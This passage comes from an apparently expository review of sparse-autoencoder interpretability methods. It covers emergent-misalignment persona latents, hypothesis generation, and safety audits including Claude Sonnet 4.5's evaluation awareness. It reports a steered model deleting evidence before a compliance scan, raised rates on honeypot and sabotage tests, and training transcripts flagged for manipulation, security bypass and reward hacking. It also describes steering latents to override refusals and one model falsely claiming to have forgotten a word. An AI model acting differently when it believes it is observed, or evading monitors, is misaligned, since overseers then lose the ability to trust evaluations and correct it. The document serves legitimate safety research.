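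The finding is weakest as evidence that dictionaries are efficient, because targeted work reached much the same result at about the same time without a dictionary. As Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe it, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's mean activations on its aligned answers from its mean activations on its misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models better behaved. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds such a direction for each layer from just 50 pairs of answers.

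The contrast gives a direction that controls the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* warns that its direction may also encode differences in content or style between the two sets of answers. The dictionary gave labels and divided the behaviour into parts. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did lead to factual errors. Soligo and colleagues could also find directions for particular kinds of misalignment, but only for kinds they had already named.

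If the discovery is a direction that controls emergent misalignment, it fails the test of economy, but if it is that the direction resembles a character, it probably passes for GPT-4o, because that model writes no reasoning that researchers could have read instead. For o3-mini, reading the reasoning might have suggested the same idea with less work. The OpenAI team says it made progress faster with the dictionary than with simpler methods, but this is an impression, and the team gives no figures to support it.

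Once someone had proposed the idea of personas, others could test it in a targeted way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, so they can't be a by-product of the training that causes misalignment. It also compares them with an equal number of random directions.

The OpenAI team describes its own case as easy. It already knew about the misbehaviour, which was common, and a language model could grade it. The retraining was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely among the largest changes inside the model. A search for a fault that nobody has noticed would have none of these advantages.

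### Concepts that predict clicks and party

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, used dictionaries to form hypotheses about texts rather than about a model. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and knows which ones attracted the most clicks. The method, HypotheSAEs, converts each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the text, and trains a small dictionary on the embeddings. A regression with a sparsity penalty then picks the 20 latents that best predict clicks. Finally, GPT-4o compares headlines that activate a latent strongly with headlines that activate it weakly and writes a label, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", which becomes a hypothesis about what predicts clicks.

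The method works only if a label predicts the outcome nearly as well as its latent does. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. Let $S$ be the gap between the average outcome when something is present and when it is absent. Then

$$S(\text{concept}) \geq S(\text{latent}) - \omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how badly the label fits the latent. When both are rare, $\omega$ is close to 1 minus the smaller of the label's precision and recall. If headlines that activate a latent beat their rivals 20 percentage points more often than other headlines do, and its label has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90, the labelled concept must be worth at least 10 points or so. In practice the bound guarantees little. In a later version of the study, labels had an average F1 score of 0.84, which would make $\omega$ at least about 0.16. Of the 15 significant effects on headlines, 14 were no larger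 than that.

The evidence therefore comes from a separate check, in which GPT-4o-mini reads texts not used in the search and marks whether each contains the labelled concept. A regression then tests whether the marks predict the outcome. This step does not use the latents' activations, so a badly labelled latent would fail it. Peng and colleagues see this as a general reason to prefer dictionaries for discovery, because people can catch an unreliable latent at this stage, while in detection or steering its errors go straight into the result.

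Movva and colleagues ran HypotheSAEs on pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, and compared it with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and then labels its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with examples to generate hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset.

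| Method | Significant on headlines, of 20 | Significant on all three datasets, of 60 | Cost on the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 20 | $11.02 |

The later version also tested the same procedure without the dictionary, and the best variant produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, so the dictionary accounts for a good part of the gain. BERTopic is still a strong alternative when money is short. It cost about a seventh as much as HypotheSAEs and found 10 significant hypotheses on the speeches and 12 on the reviews, compared with 15 on each for HypotheSAEs, but it failed almost completely on the headlines.

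Novelty is harder to judge. A marketing study by Batista and Ross had already proposed five hypotheses about the same headlines. Those five alone predicted which headline won with an AUROC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new ones raised it to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. On the speeches, 28 of 33 significant hypotheses survived a control for 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as typical of one party. These controls show that the hypotheses add information, but not that they are new ideas. For example, it was already well known that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy more than Republicans do. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls the hypotheses "more intuitive than surprising" and attributes the method's value to making the creative step systematic.

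In the later version, three researchers rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. They found 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 helpful and 29 interpretable. HypotheSAEs had 23 hypotheses that were significant, helpful and interpretable, while BERTopic, the next best, had 7. However, the raters judged whether the hypotheses were useful, not whether they were new.

A few of the results on Upworthy headlines probably pass all four tests. Headlines that mentioned environmental problems won 15 percentage points less often than others, and those that appealed to humanity's collective responsibility won 13 points less often. Upworthy showed users one of two headlines at random, so the difference in clicks was due to the headline. But the concept in the label may not be the cause, since headlines about the environment differ from others in many ways. An editor could settle this by writing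 pairs of headlines that differ only in that concept.

### Searching datasets for oddities

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea to analyse the text that language models produce and learn from. They fed each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents, which gave them a checklist of what the document contained. To compare two collections, they took the share of documents in which each latent was active in one collection and subtracted it from the share in the other. A language model condensed the largest differences into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked each hypothesis against the documents.

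Some of the results were odd enough that few people would have written a test for them. LLaVA-Next, an image-and-text model made by further training the language model Vicuna, inserted stray words such as "nobody" and "everybody" more often than Vicuna did. One of its refusals ended with "nobody likes a dirty talker". Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in its prompts 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models.

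The researchers compared their method with language models that read the documents directly and summarised the differences. For comparisons between several models, the dictionary method used 3.5 million tokens, while two versions of the direct method used 25.3 and 27.5 million. The differences it found were also larger on average. In the comparison of LLaVA-Next with Vicuna, the dictionary method still used about half as many tokens as the direct method. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had already trained the dictionary, so these figures don't include its training.

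They also planted unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in ten of the 1,000 texts in a collection. Searching for pairs of latents that occur together recovered the combinations. A language model reading the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

A case study on Tulu-3, an open model whose training data is public, shows how hard it is to judge novelty. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the responses, because answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data had missed the pattern. The researchers then wrote new prompts to test what Tulu-3 had learned. It used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and a named character, and under those conditions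 it sometimes used it in answers to coding questions too. A comparable Llama model never did.

The phrase had not surprised the dataset's makers, because it came from a formatting instruction they had described in their own paper, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The correlation in the data therefore reflects something already documented, but the spread of the habit to coding questions seems to be new. The prompts to Tulu-3 are good confirmation because they test the model's behaviour without using any latents. The method's economy is less clear than the comparison with a language model suggests, since a program that counted the most frequently repeated phrases in the responses would need almost no compute and might well have found this one.

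The dictionary has a clearer advantage for properties that a text has but doesn't mention. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding search returned a document about repetitive loops, while a search using the latents returned a document that repeated itself.

### Proteins, cells and planets

Some researchers hope to use dictionaries to learn about nature from models trained on scientific data. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews work in which dictionaries trained on ESM-2, a language model of protein sequences, yielded latents for binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and for recurring structural shapes. Biologists already knew about both, which is useful for confirming that the latents mean something, but the result is not a new discovery.

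The more ambitious results are still hypotheses. Adams and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, found latents in protein models that predict properties such as whether a protein stays stable when heated. One of these latents might depend on a pattern that biologists hadn't connected with stability. That could be a discovery, but someone would first have to alter the pattern in a real protein and measure the result.

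Posner and colleagues think the approach has a basic limitation because interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". A model can predict well without representing the causes of what it predicts. They cite an analysis of attention patterns in two single-cell models, Geneformer and scGPT, which found that the models had captured which genes tend to be active together but not which genes regulate which. In another study, researchers trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but probing showed no sign that they had learned Newton's laws. Neither study used dictionaries, but the limitation applies to them too, since a dictionary of a model's activations can't supply a mechanism the model doesn't have.

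The objection matters less when the model is only a source of ideas. The headline study tests its hypotheses on the headlines and clicks themselves, so the embedding model doesn't need to represent why people click. A biologist can treat a latent the same way. The model's shortcomings then lower the share of good ideas but don't make any confirmed idea less true. A high share of bad ideas is a much bigger problem in biology, though, because a hypothesis about a protein has to be tested in a laboratory, while a language model can check one about headlines for a few cents.

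### What happened to the other latents

That share is mostly unknown, because papers tend to describe the latents that made sense. The examples in Ferrando and colleagues' main results are the best-scoring latents across all layers. Peng and colleagues count rhyme latents among the successes of open-ended search. These latents, which were active before a model wrote the second line of a couplet, were also selected for presentation.

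The OpenAI study is more complete, since it reports narrowing 2.1 million latents to 1,000 and then to ten. Even some of the ten are hard to explain. One is labeled "misc. fiction/narration", based on a mixture of genres, and another is for first-person prose. Both can make GPT-4o misbehave, and the persona account doesn't obviously explain why. The toxic persona latent alone makes the result look simpler than it is.

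Movva and colleagues come closest to reporting a failure rate, because they count every hypothesis their method produced. On the congressional speeches, 15 of the first 20 were significant, but only 33 of 100 were when they asked for a longer list. The longer list reaches weaker latents, so a team that reports its ten best findings from a long list may be leaving out a majority that failed. These counts exclude latents that the regression didn't choose and latents that nobody could label.

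The 2026 work on emergent misalignment improves on this mainly by adding controls. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* requires a comparison with matched random directions, which shows how often a meaningless direction would have passed the same test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a paper by economists, goes further and recommends generating many hypotheses and formally testing all of them, so that the results include how many failed.

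## Searching millions of latents for the few that bear on safety

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million latents that ever became active. Reading a label for each one, at half a minute per label, would take one person about 50 working years. An auditor looking for signs of deception or sabotage can therefore read only a few hundred labels, and the rule for choosing them limits what the audit can find.

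### Starting from prompts, labels and outputs

The simplest rule is to run the model on one relevant prompt and list the most active latents on a chosen token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Three of the five were mainly about words. Long prompts make the relevant latents harder to find. Up to about 300 latents were active on an average token, so a 500-token prompt could produce 150,000 activations, many of them for punctuation and syntax.

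Contrasting two sets of prompts removes much of this clutter. A team writes several prompts that share the concept and several that resemble them in other ways, then keeps only the latents that are active on all of the first set and none of the second. Templeton and colleagues sometimes had Claude write the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. They also asked the model questions about itself, such as "What's going on in your head?", and discarded latents that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it.

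The researchers warned against treating this list as evidence of malice, because a latent for dangerous AI may also activate when a model explains that it is harmless. The contrast was also loose, since a question about the weather differs from "How do you feel?" in more than whether it concerns an AI. The "I'm fine" latent might well activate when the same question is put to a person.

Searching the labels takes even less work, but the results depend on how a language model worded them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* matched safety-related latents in the smallest Claude dictionary with counterparts in the largest. One pair was labeled "Villainous plots to take over the world" and "Expressions of desire to seize power", so a search for "take over" would find only the first.

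Ranking by influence on the output avoids labels at first. The team chooses two possible next tokens and estimates how much each latent favours one over the other. If $f_i$ is the latent's activation, $d_i$ its direction, and $g$ the gradient (how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the model's activation changes), the estimate is

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$$

A latent with an activation of 10 scores 0.1 if its direction barely affects the answer ($d_i \cdot g = 0.01$). A latent with an activation of 2 and $d_i \cdot g = 0.5$ scores 1, so it ranks higher.

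Templeton and colleagues tested attribution on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", comparing "Sacramento" with "Albany". A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers was only the 70th most active on the prompt and one for California the 97th, but both were among the five latents whose ablation changed the answer most. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other comparison tokens, the method could return latents for trivia questions in general. On a prompt asking how to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for the answer "cannot" was a general one for harmful content. Attribution is therefore useful for studying a refusal, but the team first has to know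 which behaviour it wants to explain.

### Agents that choose what to examine

AI agents can run these searches on their own. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, a user asks in ordinary words for latents related to a topic such as Spanish. The agent assembles prompts in labelled groups, records every latent's activation on each prompt, and tests which latents are more active in one group than in the others. It drops latents whose differences are too small to matter, and a language model screens the rest, keeping between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates. A second agent refines each latent's label by writing 12 prompts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not.

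This process needs prompts with group labels, as the paper acknowledges in its discussion of limitations, although it also describes the process as finding candidates "from scratch". The agent therefore automates the comparison between prompt sets, but the user still supplies the hypothesis. In the safety demonstration, the user asked for a latent for hazardous content and mentioned explosives. Steering against the direction the agent found weakened the model's refusal on one dangerous prompt but not on an unrelated illicit one, though two prompts are weak evidence that the effect is specific.

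A refined label ranked above the original for 79% of latents when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the labels, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. The evidence for the refined labels is weaker than it appears from these percentages, because each original label competed with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time. Some individual cases are more convincing, such as a latent first labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology, which turned out to depend on informal French.

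### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing, which led OpenAI's researchers to the persona latents, compares two versions of a model on the same prompts and ranks latents by how much more active they are in the later version. Researchers don't need to name a concept in advance, but the results depend on the prompts they choose. A latent for insider trading will not become more active on requests for poems. Training also changes many harmless things, such as how often a model writes lists, so a large increase is only a reason to investigate the latent further.

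A dictionary trained on the earlier version has another weakness, because it may have no latent for a concept that the later training introduced. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both versions at once. Each latent $i$ has a single activation $f_i$ but separate directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, for models A and B. One common training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h_A - \hat{h}_A\|^2 + \|h_B - \hat{h}_B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

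The directions don't have a fixed length here, so their lengths show how much each model uses the latent. If $d_i^A$ has length 0 and $d_i^B$ has length 1.5, only model B appears to use the latent.

A latent that appears to be new in model B may already exist in model A in a weaker form, because the crosscoder's penalty shortens the latent's direction in each model. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to a model's activation, and the latent has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present. The best length $d$ for the latent's direction in that model minimises $(c - d)^2 + \lambda d$, which gives $d = c - \lambda/2$, or 0 if that would be negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept that contributes 2 in model B and 0.4 in model A gets lengths of 1.5 and 0, so it appears to be missing from model A. A team can check by looking for the latent's direction in model A's own activations.

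The methods differ in what a team must supply before it starts.

| Method | What the team must supply |
|---|---|
| Most active latents on one prompt | A prompt in which the concept is present |
| Contrast between prompt sets | Prompts with and without the concept |
| Label search | A word that the label is likely to contain |
| Ranking by influence on the output | A behaviour and an alternative to it |
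| Agents | A request naming a topic |
| Model diffing or a crosscoder | Two versions of the model and prompts that might reveal a difference |

Every row except the last involves a named concept or behaviour, and even in the last row, choosing the prompts still involves guessing where the fault will appear.

### Anthropic's safety latents of 2024

The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which Templeton and colleagues described in May 2024, were the first large test of these methods on a production model. All used the residual stream at the middle layer. A coverage test later in the paper showed that a dictionary's size determined how rare a concept could be and still get a latent.

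| Latents in the dictionary | Never active in ten million tokens | Approximate number left | Rarest concept with an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | About one mention per million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | About one per 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | About one per 12 million |

The researchers mostly used prompts chosen for the purpose to find latents for security flaws in code, backdoors, scam emails, biological weapons, manipulation, secrecy, and hiding one's strength until the right moment. Steering with many of them had the expected effect. Raising the latent for unsafe code to five times its highest recorded value made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a bug that attackers can exploit. Raising the secrecy latent made it plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user, and raising the scam email latent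 overcame its refusal to write a scam email.

The researchers said their work did not show that any latent was useful for safety, only that many plausibly were. A wide range of training text includes many stories about betrayal and killer robots, so it would be odd if the model had no latents for them. They thought it more important to learn when these latents became active, for example during a jailbreak or in a model trained to hide a harmful behaviour.

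Steering a latent to five or ten times its recorded maximum shows that the direction can produce a behaviour, but the model might never reach that state by itself.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer, because it compared activations on tests that the model had taken normally. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that model diffing found four latents that became more active on misalignment tests over the course of training, labeled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the latents responded to a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. *Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that the increase came during post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves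 as an assistant.

None of the four labels mentions an evaluation, so searching the labels for that word would have missed them. Together they suggested that the model increasingly represented the tests as staged. This was a known possibility because the model often said so. On 100 honeypots, which are invented situations where a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it, the model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

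To test whether this awareness affected the model's behavior, the researchers steered against 14 directions. Four were latents found by model diffing. Six were latents found in other ways, such as checking which were active when the model mentioned a test, and one of these was labeled "Living in a simulation or dream". The last four were differences in activation between two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", with no dictionary involved.

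Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often on the honeypots. The effect on behaviour varied by direction and by test.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | More than 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
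| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model had been passing company techniques to students and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan, which it normally refused to do. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should.

Most of the nonzero honeypot rates were between 1% and 5%, or one to five prompts out of 100. Zero misaligned actions in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the smallest increases could be chance, though the larger ones are harder to explain that way. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions. In longer simulated conversations run by an AI auditor, the strongest effects again clearly exceeded those of random latents.

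The controls show that not every strong push makes the model misbehave, but the steered direction could itself push towards misbehaviour, a confounder that Nanda's team raised. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' top examples refer to good or bad conduct. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. And a model that recognises a test need not be strategically deceptive, since a suspicious scenario could remind it of its principles.

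The results on natural behaviour were more modest. The researchers collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved without mentioning testing often enough to analyse. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the four latents predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain a small part of the variation between responses. Even with the most effective steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on the honeypots no more often than its unsteered predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time. On the sabotage prompts, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%.

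Latents had no clear advantage over the simple subtractions. In the simulated conversations, the "Fake or suspicious content" latent and the fictional-versus-real subtraction were among the directions that raised several kinds of concerning behaviour. Nanda's team concluded that SAEs had not beaten ordinary steering here, despite years of work on them. The comparison wasn't exact, because the researchers gave all the latents the same strength but let the strengths of the subtracted directions vary.

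The result also differs from what Templeton and colleagues found in 2024. They built directions from the few examples they had used to find latents, and in most cases those directions failed to steer the model even where the latents succeeded. The results may differ because evaluation awareness is easier to capture in a pair of sentences, or because the newer model represents it more strongly.

The dictionary was more useful for showing what had changed, since it revealed a rise in a latent for machine-generated text without anyone writing a prompt about such text. But the discovery is weaker by the test of economy, because the model's statements had already suggested evaluation awareness.

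### Reading training transcripts in 2026

Anthropic later used latents to monitor training. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated process that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training. The process tracked latents for deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). According to another page of the notes, *White-Box Interpretability*, it flagged transcripts in which a latent reached the 99th percentile of its activation.

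The flagged episodes included strategic manipulation, attempts to bypass security, and rule-breaking while guilt-related latents were active. In one episode, the model could not delete some files and proposed emptying them instead. A latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest" in its reasoning.

A latent doesn't need to be as reliable for this use as it does for an audit. If its label is wrong, someone spends a few minutes reading an innocent transcript, and if the label is right, the transcript itself is the evidence. But the search is targeted, because someone chose to watch for deception and reward hacking. A percentile cut-off can also flag ordinary transcripts when nothing is wrong. The bigger risk is that the model deceives and none of the watched latents activates.

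### Missing, divided and silent latents

Templeton and colleagues measured how often a concept had no latent of its own. They gave the model a prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude label them. A person then judged whether any label was specific to the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets within many of them, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

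They repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. In all four, concepts whose names occurred more often in the training text were more likely to have a latent. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance. If only a third of latents stay active, the dictionary would need around three billion, about 90 times the size of Anthropic's largest.

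Mentions of a word are a poor guide for safety, though, because text about deceptive AI is fairly common but text in which an AI quietly deceives its user may be very rare. The three dictionaries also had no chat-formatted training text. However, the researchers found that one latent responded both to discussions of security flaws and to actual flawed code. If this holds generally, text that discusses a danger might be enough for a dictionary to learn a latent that also detects actual instances of it.

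A model's activations can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but a search for a single New York City latent would fail.

Larger dictionaries cause a related problem by splitting concepts. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A concept such as "concealing information from the user" might split in the same way, with separate latents for money, health, work and so on. A team that keeps only latents active on every prompt would then discard them all, because each is active on only some prompts. Varying the prompts, which normally helps to exclude accidental matches, makes this worse. A linear probe trained on all the latents' activations would recover the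 concept, but it would need labelled examples.

A latent with a suitable label can also stay inactive when it matters. The 2024 latent for "treacherous turns" was active on a complaint about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, and the one for biding one's time was active on tales of revenge. These latents track descriptions of scheming by others, and they may not become active when the model itself deceives someone.

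One experiment suggests that searching for deception latents by label could miss relevant ones. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have forgotten. They noticed that a latent for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. An auditor watching only latents labelled "deception" would have missed this latent. But the model may have been following a habit of agreeing to requests without representing its answer as a lie, in which case an inactive deception latent would be accurate.

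Absorption is another cause, since a general latent can switch off when a more specific one covers the case. The dictionary may also miss some of the relevant information. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to about a third of it may not be captured by any latent.

To measure how often a latent fails to activate when its concept is present, researchers need many cases in which they know the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this much harder than checking that the concept was present whenever the latent was active, because it is difficult to generate an unbiased set of texts about an abstract concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, they could use the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages, but there is no similarly convenient test set for deception.

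### How much an empty search shows

For a search to expose a fault, the dictionary must have a latent for it, the selection rule must pick that latent for a person to review, and the person must recognize what it means. Suppose the chances of these are 60%, 50% and 70%. The first figure matches the share of London boroughs that had a latent, and is probably too high for a rare fault. The search would then expose a fault 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21% of the time.

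If a team believed beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a serious fault, and assumes that a search never invents one, finding nothing should lower that to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.79}{0.2 \times 0.79 + 0.8} \approx 16.5\%$$

Raising all three chances to 90% would bring it down to about 6%. Repeating the search with the same dictionary helps less than calculated, because a latent missing from the dictionary will be missing every time. Using a different layer, training text or method gives more independent evidence, as does a probe for any fault the team can name.

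A team can estimate its detection rate by planting faults in a model and counting how many it finds, as blind audits do. The estimate applies best to faults like the planted ones. A team may find an obvious planted habit every time, such as praising every essay, and still have little idea how often it would find a fault that appears in one conversation in a million.

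## False discoveries when thousands of latents are tested at once

A search can also fail in the opposite way, by flagging latents that have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose a team tests each of a million latents for a difference in activation between flattering and fair replies. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a latent unrelated to flattery would show a difference at least this large by chance. If the team follows convention and counts any p-value below 0.05 as a finding, about 50,000 latents would pass even if none had any connection to flattery. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million live latents, so about 600,000 would pass.

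Such a list wouldn't look like noise to a reader. Among 50,000 latents picked at random, some will have labels such as "compliments" or "customer service", and a person looking for flattery will notice those first.

### Two corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For a million latents, 0.05 becomes 0.00000005, or one in 20 million, which is also the usual threshold in searches of the whole human genome. The chance of one or more false findings in the entire search is then at most 5%, no matter how the latents are correlated. But many real, weak effects no longer pass.

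The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The team sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and chooses an acceptable rate $q$. It then looks for the largest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports that latent and every latent ranked above it. With ten latents and $q = 0.05$, the limit rises by 0.005 at each rank.

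| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.130 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.340 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.050 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 5, so the team reports the first five latents, including the fourth, whose p-value was above its own limit. It would have reported six without a correction and only one with Bonferroni. If all ten latents were irrelevant, on average about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would have a p-value of 0.024 or less, which is 4.8% of the five reported. Extending the list to rank 6 would raise this figure to 6.8%.

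The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version holds for any correlation, but with a million tests it divides every limit by about 14.

### When relevant latents are rare

Suppose that 100 of the million latents respond to flattery and that the test detects 80% of them. At the 5% threshold, the team flags 80 relevant latents and 49,995 irrelevant ones. Only about one flagged latent in 626 is relevant, because nearly every latent tested was irrelevant and the test wrongly flags 5% of those.

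The team can test the flagged latents again on new replies, and repeat until the list is short.

| Round | Relevant latents left | Irrelevant latents left | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 64 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 51 | 125 | 29% |
| 4 | 41 | 6 | 87% |

Four rounds of testing turn a useless list of latents into a good one, but they lose more than half of the relevant ones. A single test on all the replies together, at a stricter threshold, would lose fewer.

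### The knockoff study

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used another way of controlling the false discovery rate. For each latent, the method generates an artificial twin, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents, but the method creates them without looking at the labels, so they can't carry any information about the labels that the real latents lack. A regression then predicts the label from the latents and knockoffs together, and each latent $j$ gets a score

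$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its knockoff. If the latent is irrelevant, the two are interchangeable, and the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents scoring below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score above $t$. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

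$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W_j \leq -t}{\text{number with } W_j \geq t} \leq q$$

If 40 latents score above 0.2 and three score below −0.2, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, so a team that accepts a 10% false discovery rate can report the 40.

Enkhbayar applied this method to a public dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at a 10% false discovery rate. He concluded that only about a quarter of the 512 carry information about sentiment, and that researchers who treat all active latents as meaningful will mostly report false positives.

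The 10% figure may not hold, because it requires knockoffs that are interchangeable with the latents, and Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution. A latent's activation is never negative and is often exactly zero, whereas a knockoff drawn this way is often negative and almost never exactly zero. Enkhbayar mentions this approximation in the abstract but claims in the list of contributions that the guarantee doesn't require normality. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the method would be a useful check, because every latent it selected would be a false discovery.

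The first cut removed more than 98% of the dictionary, leaving 512 latents. It ignored the sentiment labels, so it didn't make false discoveries among those 512 more likely. But the method needs more sentences than latents, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that cutting by activity may miss latents that are rare but important. His results suggest that rarely active latents can be important, since the one with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. The cut would probably remove the latents most useful to a team looking for a rare fault.

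The claim about the other three quarters is partly right. Of the 383 latents that the method did not select, 203 had positive scores and 180 did not, close to the even split expected from irrelevant latents. But the method tests whether a latent adds information that the other 511 lack, so two latents that respond to praise of the acting could make each other redundant without either being noise. An unselected latent may instead have an effect too weak for the method to detect, or respond reliably to something unrelated to sentiment. The paper also describes the latents with the most negative scores as capturing misleading patterns, but under the method's assumptions, some irrelevant latents get negative scores by chance.

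The study used one random seed and measured its classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to train it. The latents it selected are a reasonable shortlist to test on new reviews, but the study doesn't settle which latents are "real".

### How the bar and the sample change the count

Corrections for multiple testing assume that the test and the set of latents are fixed, but researchers choose both. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) describe such choices unusually openly in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies dictionaries for Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. In their intruder test, a language model sees five stretches of protein, four of which activate a given latent, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

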